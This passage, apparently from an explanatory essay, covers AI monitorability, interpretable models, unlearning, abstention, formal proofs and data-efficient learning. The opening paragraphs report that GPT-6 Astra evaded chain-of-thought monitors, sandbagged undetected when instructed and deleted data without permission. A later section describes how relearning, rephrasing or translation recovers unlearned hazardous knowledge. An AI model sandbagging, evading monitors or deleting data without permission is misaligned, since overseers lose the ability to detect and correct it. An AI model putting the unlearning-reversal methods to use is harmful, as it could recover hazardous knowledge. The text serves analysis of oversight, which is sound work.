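When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and on those tasks a monitor can check only its actions. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

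Most of these results show what Astra can do when told to, not what it tends to do. In a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for Sol. Part of the drop could come from misbehaviour the monitor could no longer detect. That probably doesn't explain most of it, because serious misbehaviour includes actions like deleting stored data without permission, which are often visible without reading the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor work, such as bad safety research, is harder to detect because a model's actions may look the same whether it is hiding its ability or making honest mistakes. OpenAI writes that if future models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

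Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this, and says it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind has said that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible.

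Training might reverse the trend. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports that models trained to pass information through their written reasoning revealed more of their shortcuts in arithmetic and code repair. But Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. They want companies to publish a measure for each of the five conditions. Each measure has appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company reports all five. Publication alone may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway.

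### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people shouldn't have to explain an opaque model after training it. She points out that an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so any separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones.

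Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If people enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests equally well. A judge can check the three rules by hand and see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge.

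Rudin suggests models that reason from past cases as one interpretable option for complex subjects. However, her claim that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones mainly concerns data with meaningful categories, such as age. SME also depends on good descriptions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds that models designed to be readable typically perform worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

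Her objection to explanations after the fact has held up better. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), such methods approximate a model's computation instead of using it directly. Interventions inside the network are more reliable, but many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. The studies of chess concepts in AlphaZero had the same difficulty.

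The company Guide Labs has tried to build a readable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and a layer of labelled concepts just before the output. The company used a library of more than 33,000 concepts to annotate the training text. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

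score = contributions of labelled concepts + contribution of everything else

A user can see how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. In their experiments, the penalty for interpretability stayed about the same as models grew.

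These are the company's own results, and the model is small by current standards. The sum also explains only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers still determine which concepts are active, and some of the score comes from unlabeled parts. In this respect, Steerling-8B is like an analogy program that gets its descriptions from a neural network, because people can read how the program uses the descriptions but not how the network produced them.

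### Removing what a system has learned

Deleting a case from a library removes it completely. To remove an example from a neural network with the same certainty, engineers have to retrain the network without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which engineers use further training to try to remove particular knowledge, such as private information or instructions for making weapons, while preserving the rest.

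So far, unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers make a model unlearn two sets of information, retrain it on one, and then ask about the other. If the second set were gone, retraining on the first shouldn't bring it back, provided neither set gives away the other. Deeb and Roger (2024) found recovery rates above 88 per cent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, summarises a study in which Łucki and colleagues attacked models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. They concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training.

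Retraining attacks are most dangerous when a company publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then train it further. But keeping the weights private isn't a complete defence. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that rephrasing a question or translating it into another language can also bring out supposedly forgotten information. Steerling-8B instead lets a user turn a concept down without retraining the model. This may help fix unwanted behaviour, but anyone with the weights could presumably turn the concept up again.

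Deleting a case doesn't always change a program's behaviour. If MoralDM has learned the wrong verdict from two similar dilemmas, removing one may leave its next answer unchanged. If a language model describes the cases for an analogy program, deleting a case doesn't remove any dangerous knowledge from the language model.

### Declining to answer

An analogical program can withhold an answer when it finds no good match, as MoralDM did when it had no relevant dilemma in memory. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) states that methods that store individual cases can recognise an input as unfamiliar because it is unlike any of those cases.

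A neural network can instead decline to answer when its confidence is low. This works best if the network is calibrated, so that answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Its owners can then send every case below a chosen confidence level to a person.

However, calibration describes an average over many cases. Suppose a Go program estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent in each of a million games and loses 10,000 of them. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but if most of those losses involve a ring of stones, an opponent who can build rings will win nearly every time while the estimate stays at 99 per cent. KataGo's estimate behaved much like this in the circular attacks, so a rule to ask for help when the estimate fell below 95 per cent would have triggered too late in many of those games.

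Engineers can also check how far a new input is from a network's training data. Ilievski and colleagues mention comparing the network's internal representations of the input and the training data, but these may leave out important features. A network that tells oranges from avocados only by colour could classify a basketball as an orange. Analogical programs have the same weakness when their descriptions leave something out. CogSketch sometimes described a handwritten two and a five in the same way, so a close match did not guarantee a correct answer.

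Refusing to decide doesn't help when doing nothing is also a choice. A driverless car that finds no precedent for a child in the road, for example, still has to brake, swerve or keep going.

### What a proof covers

People can prove that a program that follows explicit rules has certain properties. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), a program that answers a question by looking for a chain of rules leading from known facts to the answer. The chain both produces the answer and explains it. Other researchers have used s(CASP) to model aircraft electronics, check whether the design had certain properties, and find gaps in its requirements. If the model is accurate, such a proof covers every situation the model describes, including ones nobody thought to test.

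One of Tudor and colleagues' examples shows where such a guarantee ends. Their system learns two rules:

- Something flies if it is a bird and the program can't show that it is an exception.
- Penguins are exceptions.

Suppose that a neural network labels a photograph of a penguin only as "bird". The program can't show that the animal is an exception, so it proves that the penguin flies. Each step follows from the rules, but the input was incomplete. Ilievski and colleagues report that researchers can now calculate limits on how much small disturbances in the input affect some systems that combine neural networks with rules. Proving that such a system is correct remains an open problem.

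The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) can guarantee that its matches satisfy its constraints, but not that its candidate inferences are true. Ordinary logical rules offer a stronger guarantee than analogy does, because their conclusions must be true if their premises are.

A small rule can restrict a network that nobody can verify. KataGo's rule against passing too early could veto the move, so it worked whatever the network recommended. Engineers could similarly restrict an AI agent, for example by never letting it delete files outside one folder. But such rules work only when people can state the danger precisely, and nobody has a comparably simple rule for recognising a ring of stones that cannot escape capture or a manipulative answer.

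### Being able to do the task

A system that is easy to inspect protects no one if it can't do the task, because people will use a more capable system instead. Ilievski and colleagues compare three families of methods. Statistical methods, including deep learning, infer general patterns from data. Analytical methods use explicit rules or theories, and instance-based methods compare a new case with stored ones. These are seven of the ten properties in their comparison:

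| Property | Statistical | Analytical | Instance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on familiar kinds of data | yes | no | no |
| Efficient use of very large datasets | yes | no | yes |
| Complex data, such as pictures with text | yes | no | no |
| Learning from a few examples | no | yes | yes |
| Robustness to noise and unfamiliar data | no | no | yes |
| Combining known parts in new ways | no | yes | no |
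| Explainable predictions | no | yes | no |

Programs built around SME belong partly to both of the last two families, since they match explicit relations and store individual cases. Even with the strengths of both, they would still be unable to handle complex data. The entries are strict yes-or-no judgements based on the literature, not measurements, and some now look too harsh. For instance, the latest language models clearly can learn from a few examples in a prompt.

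Delphi handles a much wider range of situations than MoralDM, which shows how large the practical difference can be. Interpretable methods are most useful for narrow decisions that people can already describe well, as Rudin showed with predicting rearrest. They are much less useful for supervising an agent that writes software, browses the web and talks to customers.

### Language models with rules and precedents

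Combining the two approaches could provide the wide coverage of a language model and the explicit reasoning steps of a symbolic program. In chatbots described by Tudor and colleagues, a language model translates a user's message into logical statements, the symbolic system s(CASP) reasons with them, and the language model turns the result back into English. If the conversation is about *Titanic*, for example, the chatbot can suggest *Catch Me If You Can* because Leonardo DiCaprio acts in both. Tudor and colleagues, who work on s(CASP) themselves, offer such applications as evidence that it can make AI trustworthy.

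In a related method, which Lyu and colleagues call Faithful CoT, a language model writes a short program that then calculates the answer. Young describes this as faithful by construction, because running the program produces the answer. However, the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be turned into a program, and even when the calculation is faithful, the model can still have mistranslated the question when writing the program.

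A hybrid isn't always more accurate than its parts. Delphi-Hybrid, for example, beat Delphi only on deliberately difficult questions. But when a language model translates and a symbolic program reasons, engineers can test the two steps separately.

A hybrid can also use cases instead of rules. In *Case Repositories*, Feng and colleagues proposed collecting questions that people might ask an AI system, having experts identify the details that matter, and asking the public to judge the answers. A language model could then use the judged cases as precedents. People may agree more easily on a particular case than on a general principle. Anyone could also read the collection and challenge it.

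But putting precedents in a language model's prompt doesn't determine how the model applies them, and it may overlook a useful one, as GPT-3 did with the story about the general. A structure-mapping program could choose the precedent and show which parts of it correspond to the new question, so people could inspect at least that step. The retrieval problems from earlier experiments would remain, since superficial similarities can hide the best precedent.

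### Learners that need much less data

Several companies are trying to build powerful systems that learn from far fewer examples. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. It hopes to build models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience. According to Observer, Adaption Labs raised $50 million in early 2026 for models that learn efficiently and adapt continuously to their users. These are the companies' own goals and claims, not independent results.

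Observer also mentions Ineffable Intelligence, the new company of David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. The company plans to train models through experience rather than by feeding them data. This wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of examples they need, since AlphaGo Zero used no human games but needed millions of games against itself.

If any of these companies succeeds, governments may find it harder to control who can build strong AI. Many proposed controls rely on the fact that training needs huge amounts of computing power. A common estimate for the number of operations is

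6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With a hundredth of the data and the same number of weights, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴, and fall below the threshold without being any less capable. Removing dangerous documents from the training data would also protect less if a model could learn the same thing from a few pages that someone supplied later.

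Needing less data doesn't always mean needing less computing. A data-efficient method may go through each example many more times or use a much larger network. CompressARC used more computing to make up for having less data, on a small scale. If future methods do the same on a larger scale, limits on chips could still work, but limits on data could become almost useless.

Such systems may also be easier to supervise, because people could read everything they learned from. Patel estimates that a person hears and sees 200 million words before adulthood. Reading that many at 250 words a minute would take about seven working years, which a company could divide among a few dozen people. Reading a hundred trillion tokens would take more than two million working years.

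Even so, reviewers would have to recognise harmful examples, and each one they missed might have a greater effect because the system learns more from each example. Continuous learning makes this harder, because some examples would arrive after the safety tests. Adaption Labs wants user feedback to change a model's behaviour immediately, so engineers would have to check both the version they released and what each model later learned from its users.
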